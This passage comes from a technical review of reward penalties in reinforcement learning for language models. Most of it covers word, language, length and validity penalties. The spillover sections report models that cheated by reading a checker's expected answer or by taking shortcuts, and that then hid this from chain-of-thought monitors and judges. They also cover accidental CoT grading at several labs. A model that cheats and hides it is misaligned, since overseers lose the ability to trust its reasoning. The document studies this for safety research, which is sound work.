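The last two assumptions are compatible, because one method penalises the number of marker words and the other penalises their density. If an answer becomes half as long and contains half as many marker words, the number falls but the density stays the same. Both methods shortened the answers of the same 7-billion-parameter model, by 35% and 28%, and slightly raised its average accuracy, though on partly different tests.

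A model can also start using marker words more often without being rewarded for them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek rewarded only for correct answers and the required format. Partway through training, the model suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when reconsidering its work. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the whole run. This fits the view that marker words often accompany useful checking, but it does not show that the checking caused the improvement.

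### Keeping the reasoning in one language

DeepSeek-R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For someone who reads only one of those languages, the foreign words are themselves the problem, whereas "wait" is at most a sign of one. When DeepSeek trained the successor model, R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. This works like a rate penalty, so the model loses 0.05 if 50 of 1,000 words are in another language.

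Mistral used a pass-or-fail bonus for the same purpose, after early experiments produced a mixture of English, Chinese and Russian. According to *Magistral*, the software removes formulas and code, then applies a language classifier to the problem, the reasoning and the answer separately. If all three are in the same language, the model gets an extra 0.1 reward. Mistral also translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and instructed the model to use the user's language.

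In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) use a much stricter pass-or-fail rule. If their detector finds a second language in the reasoning or the answer, the total reward is −1, even if the answer is correct. They describe Magistral's bonus as one of several "soft" rewards that constrain a model only weakly. Since that bonus is also pass-or-fail, its weakness must come from its small size or from what the classifier fails to detect.

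The table compares the three rewards, assuming that a correct answer earns 1 in DeepSeek's system, every answer has the required format, and Magistral's classifier identifies only the main language of a text. It leaves out DeepSeek's format reward and a bonus in Zhang and colleagues' system for reasoning that matches the model's English reasoning.

| Answer | DeepSeek-R1 | Magistral | Zhang and colleagues |
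|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all in the target language | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Correct, 5% of the reasoning in another language | 1.95 | 1.10 | −1 |
| Correct, all in another language | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1 |
| Wrong, all in the target language | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |

Magistral's rule still gives the full bonus to an answer with a few stray words, so the bonus doesn't directly discourage light mixing. DeepSeek's rule lowers the reward slightly for every stray word, and standard GRPO can magnify that reduction. If 16 answers are all correct and only one contains foreign words, that answer gets an advantage of about −3.9 whether the foreign words make up 2% or 20% of its reasoning.

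The size of the bonus determines how much accuracy a model can lose by staying in the user's language and still earn a higher reward on average. In Magistral's system, a correct answer earns 0.9 more than a wrong one, so a bonus of 0.1 outweighs a fall of up to 11 percentage points in the chance of being correct. Under the table's assumptions, DeepSeek's language reward would outweigh almost any loss of accuracy.

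Reports differ on how much language rewards reduce accuracy. DeepSeek tested its reward on a 7-billion-parameter model and found similar results in mathematics and slightly worse ones in coding. Mistral reports that its method maintained performance on reasoning tasks, but gives no comparison with a run without the bonus. Its larger model, Magistral Medium, solved 73.6% of AIME 2024 problems in English and between 63.7% and 69.3% in six other languages. Mistral suggests that having to reason in those languages may explain the gap, but adds that the gap was roughly similar before this training. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues in which a language reward reduced the drift into other languages but caused a large drop in accuracy.

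These results cannot show whether accuracy falls less with a graded language reward or a pass-or-fail one. DeepSeek and Mistral used different models, training problems and languages, and their rewards differed in size as well as in whether they were graded. DeepSeek checked only the chain of thought, while Mistral also checked the answer. DeepSeek compared training with and without the reward, whereas Mistral compared one trained model's performance across languages.

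Mistral did directly compare graded and pass-or-fail rewards for programming tasks, training a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the software discarded only a third as much data for lack of variation in reward, but the final score on a coding benchmark was 2% lower than with a pass-or-fail reward. This agrees with the other coding experiments that found little lasting benefit from partial credit. The result may not apply to mixed languages, because a text with half as many foreign words is already easier to read, whereas a program that passes half its tests may need a new approach.

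A strict language rule also works only if the model sometimes follows it. Zhang and colleagues started from small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version reasons in the prompt's language when that is English or Chinese, but often fails to when it is Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu. The 1.5-billion-parameter version stayed in Japanese on only 0.7% of Japanese test problems. At that rate, about 95% of groups of eight answers would contain none that passes.

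Zhang and colleagues therefore began with supervised training on about 20,000 correct answers in five languages, each written entirely in the language of its question. For reinforcement learning, they chose questions that the model answered correctly and in the right language on some but not all of eight attempts. The trained models kept to the language of the question almost 100% of the time. Without the language penalty, accuracy rose, but the model answered everything in English.

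## How strict should the penalty be? Emotion labels and process diagrams

The penalties that keep a model's reasoning in one language range from a lost bonus of 0.1 to a total reward of −1, but their developers also used different models and data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of strictness. Three small studies come close to varying only the penalty. In all three, the researchers chose the settings to compare in advance instead of adjusting λ automatically, as is common in robotics.

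### Near-synonyms at no cost

*AffectGPT-RL* describes a model that watches a short video clip and names the emotions of the person in it, using any words it likes. Human annotators have labelled each clip with one or more emotion words. Because "joyful" is as good an answer as "happy", the scoring software merges similar words before comparing the two lists:

1. It reduces forms such as "happier" and "happiness" to one word.
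2. It replaces synonyms with a single word.
3. It replaces each specific emotion with a broader one, using an *emotion wheel*, a chart that sorts emotions into families.
4. It deletes duplicates.

If the answer then contains g emotions, the true labels contain t, and c emotions appear in both, the score is 2c / (g + t). The software averages this score over five wheels.

A near-synonym of a word already on the list is usually merged with that word, so it doesn't lower the score. It may even raise it, because two words that belong to the same family on one wheel can belong to different families on another. A guess at a new emotion increases g, but it still raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.67, any guess with a chance above one in three raises the expected score. During training, the model learned to write long lists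 full of near-synonyms, which were slow to produce and hard to read.

The remedy multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on n, the number of words in the answer, and m, the number of true labels. The factor is 1 if n is at most m. For longer answers, the paper compares three formulas. The table gives each factor for six words and three true labels, followed by test scores out of 100 on 532 clips.

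| Penalty | Factor | n = 6, m = 3 | Score, one run | Score, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 | 67.74 |
| Middle | m / n | 0.50 | 67.79 | 68.05 |
| Loosest | log m / log n | 0.61 | 68.05 | 68.00 |
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 68.39 | – |

Suppose the six words name each of the three true emotions twice. Without a penalty, the list receives the full reward of 1, the same as a list that names each emotion once. The penalties reduce the six-word list's reward to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.61, so the shorter list receives more.

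The formula meant to be the loosest can be stricter than the others when a clip has few true labels. With one true label, log m is zero, so any answer of two or more words gets no reward, while the other two formulas still give a two-word answer half its reward. With two true labels and a three-word answer, the loosest formula's factor is 0.63 and the middle one's is 0.67. The intended order holds only with three or more true labels.

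According to the paper, all three penalties stopped the overlong lists, though it gives no list lengths. Looser penalties scored higher in the single runs, but the repeated runs don't show a steady trend. In the repeated runs, the middle and loosest penalties have practically equal scores. The strictest is about 0.3 points behind, which is about as much as the middle penalty's score rose between its single run and its three-run mean. The revised version of Lian's *AffectGPT-R1* (2025), an earlier paper on the same project, gives 67.44 for the strictest penalty and the same single-run scores for the others. All these differences are small compared with the effect of reinforcement learning itself, which raised the score from 62.52 to 68.39 without any penalty.

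The unpenalised model's small lead is also doubtful, because the test uses the same scoring method that the model had learned to exploit. Some of that lead may come from its extra guesses.

Limiting the number of words in training did not teach the model when a single word is enough. On four tests that ask only whether a clip is positive or negative, the final model averaged 83.0, while the model without reinforcement learning averaged 84.2. The paper attributes this partly to the final model still naming too many subtle emotions.

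### Why the strictest penalty backfired

The strictest penalty also caused what *AffectGPT-RL* calls "reward degradation". The paper doesn't define the term, but it probably means that the average reward fell during training. Such a fall suggests that the updates were pushing the model in a bad direction or were too noisy to help.

One likely cause is that the strictest formula makes the score depend more on a list's length than on its content. Suppose a clip has three true emotions. One answer names three emotions, only one of them correct, and scores 0.33. Another names five, including all three correct ones, and scores 0.75 before the penalty.

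| Penalty | Three words, one right | Five words, three right |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Loosest | 0.33 | 0.51 |

Only the strictest penalty gives the worse answer a higher reward. If such cases are common, training with that penalty shortens the lists but also removes correct labels, and the part of the reward that measures accuracy falls.

The model also has to predict how many words the annotators chose, which can't be determined from the clip. Under the strictest formula, a list of four words keeps its full reward if there are four true labels, half if there are three, and a third if there are two. Under the middle formula, it would keep three quarters with three true labels and half with two. A strict penalty therefore turns small disagreements among annotators into large differences in reward, which makes the updates noisier. Training used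 groups of only four answers, so averaging did little to reduce this noise.

The finished model was only slightly worse, whatever had degraded. The practical argument against the strictest formula is that it had no benefit over the looser ones, which also stopped the long lists.

### A penalty for diagrams that software cannot draw

In the emotion study, the penalty grew with the length of the list. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, instead varied the size of a pass-or-fail penalty. Their models read a description of a business process and write a file that software turns into a diagram of tasks, decisions and arrows. The software rates each diagram from 0 to 1 on three qualities:

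- *Syntactic quality* covers 16 drawing rules, such as that branches which split must later rejoin.
- *Pragmatic quality* combines 15 measures of how easy the diagram is to understand, many of which favour small, simple diagrams.
- *Semantic quality* combines seven measures of similarity to a reference diagram.

The reward for a valid diagram is the average of the three scores. A file is invalid if the software can't turn it into a diagram or if the diagram has fewer than two elements. An invalid file earns −1 in some runs and 0 in others.

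The researchers first trained two models to imitate example diagrams, then applied an algorithm similar to GRPO with groups of four outputs. They ran the version with −1 using two separately written programs, so two runs have the same reward formula. The quality scores in the table are averages over valid diagrams only.

| Model | Reward for invalid output | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic | Valid, out of 105 |
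|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No reinforcement learning | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1, other program | 0.869 | 0.923 | 0.592 | 101 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | No reinforcement learning | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −1 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −1, other program | 0.876 | 0.922 | 0.584 | 101 |
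| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 104 |

For Llama, changing the penalty from −1 to 0 made no significant difference. Rombach and colleagues explain this by saying that the model rarely produced invalid output even before reinforcement learning, so the penalty seldom applied. Their own figures contradict this, because 69 of the model's 105 outputs were invalid at that stage.

A better explanation is that a reward of 0 is already a penalty. Valid diagrams scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on average before reinforcement learning, so an invalid file scored far below the valid ones in its group even without a negative reward. This gap was enough to raise the number of valid outputs from 36 to 99 for Llama and from 78 to 104 for Qwen.

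With a reward of 0, Qwen's syntactic quality fell from 0.888 to 0.750 and its pragmatic quality rose from 0.923 to 0.964. The model had converged on a template and produced a small, simple diagram whatever the description. The diagrams satisfied about 12 of the 16 rules, and their syntactic scores had a standard deviation of only 0.002.

### Why Qwen settled on a template

Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty of −1 preserved variety because different descriptions need different diagrams, so a model can't stay valid on all of them by relying on one template. But the template was valid on 104 of 105 descriptions, more than the penalised model's varied diagrams were, so using it would have been a better way to avoid the penalty.

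Another possible explanation is the way training normalises rewards. Suppose a group contains three valid diagrams with rewards of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and one invalid file. If the invalid file earns 0, the advantages are +0.72, +0.57, +0.43 and −1.72. If it earns −1, they are +0.64, +0.58, +0.51 and −1.73. The larger penalty hardly changes the pressure against the invalid file, but it shrinks the gap in advantage between the best and worst valid diagrams from 0.29 to 0.13. It may therefore have slowed Qwen's drift towards simpler diagrams, which are the easiest way to raise the quality score. The size of the penalty has no effect in groups without an invalid file.

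Qwen's template did not earn the highest score available under its training reward, which counted invalid outputs as 0. Under that reward, the template averages 0.746 on the test descriptions, while the model trained with −1 averages 0.762. If invalid outputs count as −1, the template scores higher, at 0.737 to 0.724, although this lead depends on just three extra valid diagrams. Each model therefore outscores the other under the reward the other was trained on. This suggests that Qwen got stuck on a template early in training and never found the better diagrams.

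In runs that skipped the imitation stage, the effect of the penalty depended on the model. Qwen's syntactic quality was again lower with a reward of 0 (0.784) than with −1 (0.875). Llama's was 0.850 with a reward of 0 but collapsed to a narrow cluster around 0.664 with −1. A larger penalty therefore doesn't reliably prevent collapse.

Chance may account for some of this. In the runs without imitation, the two programs with identical reward formulas gave Llama syntactic scores of 0.664 and 0.839, with 88 and 39 valid outputs respectively. That difference is larger than the effect of the penalty on Qwen. The significance tests compare finished models on the same descriptions, so they don't measure whether a second training run would have given the same result. Qwen's repeated runs agreed much more closely, which makes its result more credible. Even so, the evidence shows that training with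 a reward of 0 can end in a template, but not how often it will.

The study also tested unequal weights, giving one of the three qualities three fifths of the total and the others one fifth each. When training started from the models trained on examples, this significantly improved the favoured quality in only one of six cases, Qwen's pragmatic quality. Llama's syntactic score was lower when the reward favoured drawing rules (0.662) than under equal weights (0.926).

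### Changing from graded to pass-or-fail

A designer who can't decide between a strict and a lenient reward could use both in turn. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, tested this on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, using GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps. The "hard" reward is pass-or-fail, with 1 for a correct answer and a small bonus for the required format. The "continuous" reward combines four graded scores:

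- 40% for how close the answer is to the correct number
- 25% for how predictable the text is to a language model
- 20% for the length of the reasoning and its use of step words and mathematical symbols
- 15% for agreement between the reasoning and the final answer

Two further runs mixed these rewards. One switched gradually from the continuous reward to the hard one between steps 50 and 150, and the other switched from hard to continuous. On 100 test problems, the model scored 40% with the hard reward, 28% with the continuous one and 33% with either schedule.

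The continuous reward does little to separate right answers from near misses. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 90 gets 93% of the credit for closeness and loses less than 0.03 of the total reward. Step words such as "first" and "second" can add as much as 0.06, so a wrong answer with more of these words can earn more than a correct one. The poor result is evidence against this mixture of scores, but it provides little evidence about a penalty that counts actual errors.

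The comparison of schedules is even weaker. With one run per reward and 100 test problems, a seven-point gap could easily be chance. The published settings also place the transition between steps 3 and 7 and generate two answers per problem, while the text gives steps 50 to 150 and four answers. If the settings are right, the run that started with the continuous reward used the hard reward for almost all of training. Its seven-point deficit would then mostly reflect variation between two nearly identical runs.

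Sahoo writes in the abstract that the schedules made training faster and more stable. However, the hard reward reached its best accuracy at step 5 and both schedules at step 4, a negligible difference. The schedule from continuous to hard also had the least stable rewards of the four runs.

A graded start had little room to help in this setting. *RL Grokking Recipe* reported a large gain from switching to pass-or-fail scoring, but on programming tasks where every early attempt had failed. In Sahoo's runs, training accuracy started at 62.5%, so the hard reward could distinguish good attempts from bad ones even in the first steps.

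## Words fined in the answer that also vanish from the reasoning

JetBrains penalised "wait" where it did not belong, but exempted the Thinking version's reasoning on mathematics and logic problems. Exempting reasoning from a penalty may not stop the penalty from changing it. In 2025, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, penalised a word only in a model's answers and found that it could disappear from the chain of thought as well. They call this effect *feedback spillover* in *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*.

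Developers read chains of thought to find out whether a model is cheating or planning something harmful, and spillover could remove evidence of either. Losing a stock phrase from the reasoning is unlikely to matter.

### One word in a puzzle

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on a puzzle from Reasoning Gym, a collection of text-based tasks. The model reads descriptions of several objects, such as a shiny metal cube, along with whether each one activates a detector. It then has to work out whether a new object would do so. It writes a chain of thought, then its answer and a brief explanation.

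The reward was

r = r_task − λ · min(N, M)

where N is the number of times "detector" occurs in the answer and explanation. This is a capped penalty, with the cap at M uses. The chain of thought doesn't appear in the formula, so the model could use the word there as often as it liked.

Results varied between runs, so the researchers trained the model many times. With the penalty, the word generally became rare in both the answer and the reasoning, and in some runs it disappeared from the reasoning entirely.

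The experiment did not include a pass-or-fail penalty on the same word, so it cannot show whether grading strengthens spillover. The two proposed mechanisms would work with either kind of penalty.

### How the penalty reaches the reasoning

One reason is that the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer. An update that makes "detector" less likely in the answer can also make it less likely in the reasoning, particularly if the model hardly distinguishes between the two.

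The other mechanism is that each token depends on the text before it. A model that has just written "detector" several times in its reasoning is more likely to write it again in the answer. Suppose half the chains of thought contain the word, every answer is correct, and the penalty is 0.5 for a single use. If the word appears in 80% of the answers that follow a chain containing it and 40% of the others, the average penalties are 0.4 and 0.2. The overall average is 0.3, so rollouts with "detector" in the reasoning have an average advantage of −0.1 and the others have +0.1. Training applies the advantage to every token in the rollout, which makes reasoning without the word more likely.

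The policy gradient assigns credit correctly here, because the reasoning does affect the size of the penalty. If the answers used the word equally often after both kinds of reasoning, the advantages would average to zero and this mechanism would have no effect.

Each mechanism suggests a different remedy. To avoid shared parameters, the researchers trained two models together, a "mind" that writes the chain of thought and a "face" that writes the answer. This setup is a simplified version of a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo. The penalized word sometimes remained in the reasoning, but results varied widely between runs. The researchers regard this as some evidence for the method. They also see its incomplete success as some evidence for the other mechanism, because the mind still received more reward when its reasoning led the face to avoid the word.

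In reply to a comment, they proposed a change to the update that would deal with this. Let g_reasoning be the parameter change that would make the reasoning tokens more likely, and g_answer the same for the answer tokens. The ordinary update is

(r_task − penalty) · (g_reasoning + g_answer)

and the modified one is

r_task · g_reasoning + (r_task − penalty) · g_answer

In the example above, all the answers are correct, so the reasoning tokens would have an advantage of zero whether or not they included "detector". In exchange, the designer gives up some reward, because the model no longer learns reasoning that helps it avoid the penalty.

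The table shows which routes remain open under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Through shared parameters | Through the reward for reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary update | Open | Open |
| Two models, ordinary update | Closed | Open |
| One model, penalty withheld from the reasoning | Open | Closed |
| Two models, penalty withheld from the reasoning | Closed | Closed |

Using two models means keeping both in memory, and the second must process the whole chain of thought before it can answer. The researchers estimate that this at most doubles the computation. In one setting, their two-model runs took about 30% longer, with no attempt to make them efficient. Writing the answer is the easier job, so a smaller model might be able to do it.

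### A task that required cheating

In the detector puzzle, losing the word did not hide anything important. So the researchers built a second task that required the model to cheat, to see whether the signs of cheating would disappear from its reasoning.

The model sees a grid of zeros and ones and has to find the size of the largest connected group of ones. It can type commands into a terminal, and it submits its answer by running a checking program. The program's code contains the expected answer, but the researchers changed that answer by adding a random nonzero number, so a correct solution fails. To pass, the model must either read the expected answer in the code or alter the program.

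In one set of runs, the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth", the program's name for the expected answer, when it appeared in the explanations that accompany the commands. The phrase almost vanished from the reasoning too, while the model passed as often as before. The model still read the expected answer but usually referred to it in other words.

Another set used a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, instead of the word count to assess whether the explanation showed that the model was reading the code. The judge answered yes or no, and the software calculated a score from the probabilities of the two answers. The penalty therefore depended on those probabilities, and the number of mentions mattered only if it changed them.

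During training, the model mentioned reading the code less in both its explanations and its reasoning. The average pass rate was 82.6% with the penalty and 93.8% without it. In most rollouts, the explanation was misleading about whether the model had access to the code, which did not happen in the runs without a penalty.

The pass rate helps show how often the model cheated, whatever it wrote in its reasoning. Since an honest solution fails, nearly every pass must have involved cheating. One commenter read the researchers' charts as showing that the judge's average score for the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, a drop of 59%, while the pass rate fell by 11 percentage points. The commenter suggested that the penalty might have reduced the bad behaviour, or that hiding it made the model perform somewhat worse.

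The researchers replied that these runs lasted only 10,000 episodes. In a single run of 40,000 episodes, the score for the reasoning fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%. With longer training, the model mentioned reading the code less and passed slightly more often, which is hard to explain if it was learning to stop cheating. However, some passes may have come from altering the program, which the judge did not check for.

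### How far the result goes

All of these experiments used one small model. Several commenters expected less spillover in larger models, which may separate reasoning from answering more sharply. One suggested telling the model that only its answer could be penalized, to see whether its reasoning would stay the same. The researchers had not yet tested any other model but agreed to do so.

A single word is also easy to suppress everywhere, because training could lower the probability of "detector" in all contexts without teaching the model anything about hiding its behaviour. The researchers agreed that this was a strong reason to be sceptical of the word penalties on their own, and said it was their main reason for trying the judge. The judge's results are harder to explain this way, because no single word determines whether an explanation reveals what the model did.

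Another commenter objected that the second task was highly artificial. Cheating took little or no reasoning, the model had to do it every time, and the reward penalised explanations that were almost a form of reasoning themselves. The researchers accepted these points but said they had not needed to search for the effect. "Detector" and "ground truth" were the first words they tried, although they tried several prompts for the judge before the penalty behaved reasonably. One reader spent two hours checking the judge's code with one of the researchers and found no errors.

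The model also didn't need the missing words to solve either task. The experiments therefore show that a penalty on answers can make a chain of thought less informative, but not that a model can hide reasoning it depends on. The researchers agreed with this distinction. A commenter proposed a harder version of the puzzle, in which several detectors with different rules feed into a final one, so the model would have to reason about them explicitly. If the word still appeared in its reasoning, chains of thought would be more reliable for difficult tasks than these results suggest.

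The researchers planned to use larger models and more complex penalties next. A follow-up paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, appeared in November 2025.

For someone who wants to remove a verbal habit, it is useful to count the word in the reasoning as well as in the answer, because a penalty on the answer alone could make it rarer in both. That could be a problem for "wait", which may accompany useful checks, unlike "detector", which was dispensable.

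### Counting a deed and counting its mention

The second task involves both reading the expected answer and mentioning in the text that it was read. The software recorded every command, so it could have penalised the reading directly. Instead, it removed the commands from the text before passing the explanation to the judge, so the judge could penalise only the mentions. The researchers designed it this way to study the effect of such a penalty.

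If the designer objects only to a word itself, such as "galactic", then removing the word solves the problem. Similarly, a robot cannot reduce its contacts with a hazard by describing them differently. But when text is only evidence of some other behaviour, a model can stop writing the text and keep the behaviour.

Suppose passing the task earns 1 and failing earns 0, as in the terminal task, where the model can pass only by cheating. The table compares a count penalty of 0.5 per mention, a pass-or-fail penalty of 0.5 for one or more mentions, and a penalty of 1.5 for the cheating itself, assuming the detector never misses anything.

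| Behaviour | Count of mentions | Any mention | Deed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not cheat, and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats and mentions it three times | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cheats and mentions it once | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cheats and never mentions it | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

Both penalties on mentions give the highest reward to cheating without mentioning it. Raising the penalty weight doesn't change this, because a model that never mentions the cheating never incurs the penalty. The count penalty may even teach the model to hide its cheating faster, because it rewards each reduction in mentions, which is also what makes it useful against stray words.

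Only the penalty on cheating itself makes honest failure the best choice, and real detectors miss some cheating. If cheating adds g to the task reward, the detector finds it with probability d, and the penalty weight is λ, then cheating raises the expected reward whenever g is greater than dλ. With g = 1 and d = 0.25, the weight has to exceed 4 to deter cheating. If the model then learns to cheat in ways the detector finds only 10% of the time, the weight has to exceed 10.

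Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, uses this kind of incentive analysis to argue that more training can make a model less safe. When breaking a rule earns more reward on average than obeying it, even after penalties, training can favour a model that treats the rule as an obstacle over one that treats it as information about what the designer wants. Baum says better monitoring helps but does not remove the incentive to evade it. He also argues that training can favour *motivated reasoning*, which works towards a convenient conclusion, even when the reward does not evaluate the reasoning directly. His analysis covers what reward can favour, not how often training will produce it.

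### Penalties that reached the reasoning by accident

Many developers avoid penalising the chain of thought because the words in it are mostly mentioned rather than used. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training against a chain-of-thought monitor could leave the unwanted behaviour in place while the monitor stopped detecting it. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, likewise found that penalising certain words in the reasoning did not change the underlying method a model used to solve its task.

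Google later observed a similar effect in a training run that it had not designed as an experiment. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an analysis of this small run, which was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

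- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent.
- The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A designer who looked only at the words would have concluded that the penalty was working, even though the behaviour was becoming more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from about 89 to 80. The words would therefore have declined much faster than the number of hacks the model mentioned.

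In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the frequency of such words stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although the comparison covers only two runs.

OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. In some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the models that scored rollouts could read the chain of thought. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

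The AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined this evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and mostly agreed with OpenAI. The accidental grading affected only 1.5% of rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so a model that openly discussed one gave the detector direct evidence of it. That difference may explain why only Google saw a clear change.

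An average can stay constant while a rare but important kind of mention disappears. In the review's hypothetical example, a model refers to harmful goals in 0.1% of the affected rollouts and receives a lower reward each time. That would be only 15 rollouts in a million, but in a very large training run it might be enough to teach the model to leave out those references. OpenAI's measure of monitoring might not change, because the rest of the reasoning would be the same.

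Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research, the chain of thought could be scored in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood warns that if developers use such models to start off the reasoning of later ones, the later models could partly inherit any habit of concealment.

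Developers can prevent these accidents by hiding the reasoning from whatever scores the rollout, and OpenAI now has an automated system that looks for violations. Hiding the reasoning doesn't prevent spillover, which can occur whenever the answer is penalized. According to the review of OpenAI's investigation, it is very plausible that spillover affects the chain of thought more than the small amount of accidental scoring did.

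## Verbal habits: removing the cause or adding penalties

The MATS researchers penalised words that the model used because they came up in its task. Reinforcement learning can also create a verbal habit, as it did with "galactic" and "Okay". A developer who finds such a habit can remove the reward that caused it, as OpenAI did in 2026 after its models kept mentioning goblins. Baldo and colleagues instead kept their reward model and added penalties during training as habits appeared.

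### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

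Mentions of "goblin" rose again with GPT-5.4, and the cause became clearer. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of the word. The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style explains more of it. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, this reward gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

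This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions without those instructions grew by nearly the same proportion. Training under one prompt changes parameters that the model uses under every prompt. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
2. Goblins become more common in the model's rollouts.
3. Developers reuse some rollouts as examples for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate them.
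4. The model mentions goblins more readily, including in later rollouts.

OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too.

An experiment on small models supports this account. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate answers that always mentioned a goblin. Some of the training used a persona prompt, which tells the model to play a character, and some did not. The table shows how often the models then mentioned goblins.

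| Supervised training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without instructions | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without instructions, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training only with a persona prompt hardly affected answers to other prompts. Once the habit had entered the model's ordinary answers, the same training made it more common everywhere. Reusing goblin-filled rollouts as general examples could have had this effect at OpenAI. Even 0.4% may be a large relative increase for such a rare word, so the experiment doesn't rule out some direct spread from the Nerdy reward. The experiment also taught the habit by imitation, whereas OpenAI's reward only made it more likely.

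A KL penalty can limit the spread of a verbal habit to other prompts, even if no one has identified the word. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. Penalising changes in how the model behaved without instructions reduced this to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed high.

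### Why removing the reward mattered

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered out training data that contained creature words. The goblin references came from a faulty reward, not a faulty graded penalty. If OpenAI had kept that reward and added a penalty on "goblin", the two would have worked against each other.

Suppose the faulty reward adds 0.3 to any answer that mentions a creature. The table shows the combined effect of that reward and a penalty on the word "goblin".

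| Arrangement | Answer with "goblin" | Answer with "troll" | No creature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reward | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Faulty reward, penalty of 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Faulty reward, penalty of 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Reward removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward removed, penalty of 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the smaller penalty, mentioning a goblin still earns a net reward. With the larger one, training discourages goblins but continues to favour trolls. Removing the reward ends the incentive to mention any creature, including those nobody thought to penalise.

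However, removing the reward doesn't make the model unlearn the habit, because under the fourth row it has no reason to prefer answers without creatures. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against creatures to Codex, its programming tool. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study from the marketing firm Graphite, dates the overuse to GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.5. That suggests later models lost the habit, but the study gives this range in a passing remark, not as a measurement.

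### How Dynalize finds and penalises a habit

OpenAI could remove one reward for style and keep the rest of its training. Baldo and colleagues could not do the same, because their preference reward model was also their only measure of a good reply. Their method, Dynalize, leaves it in place and repeats these steps:

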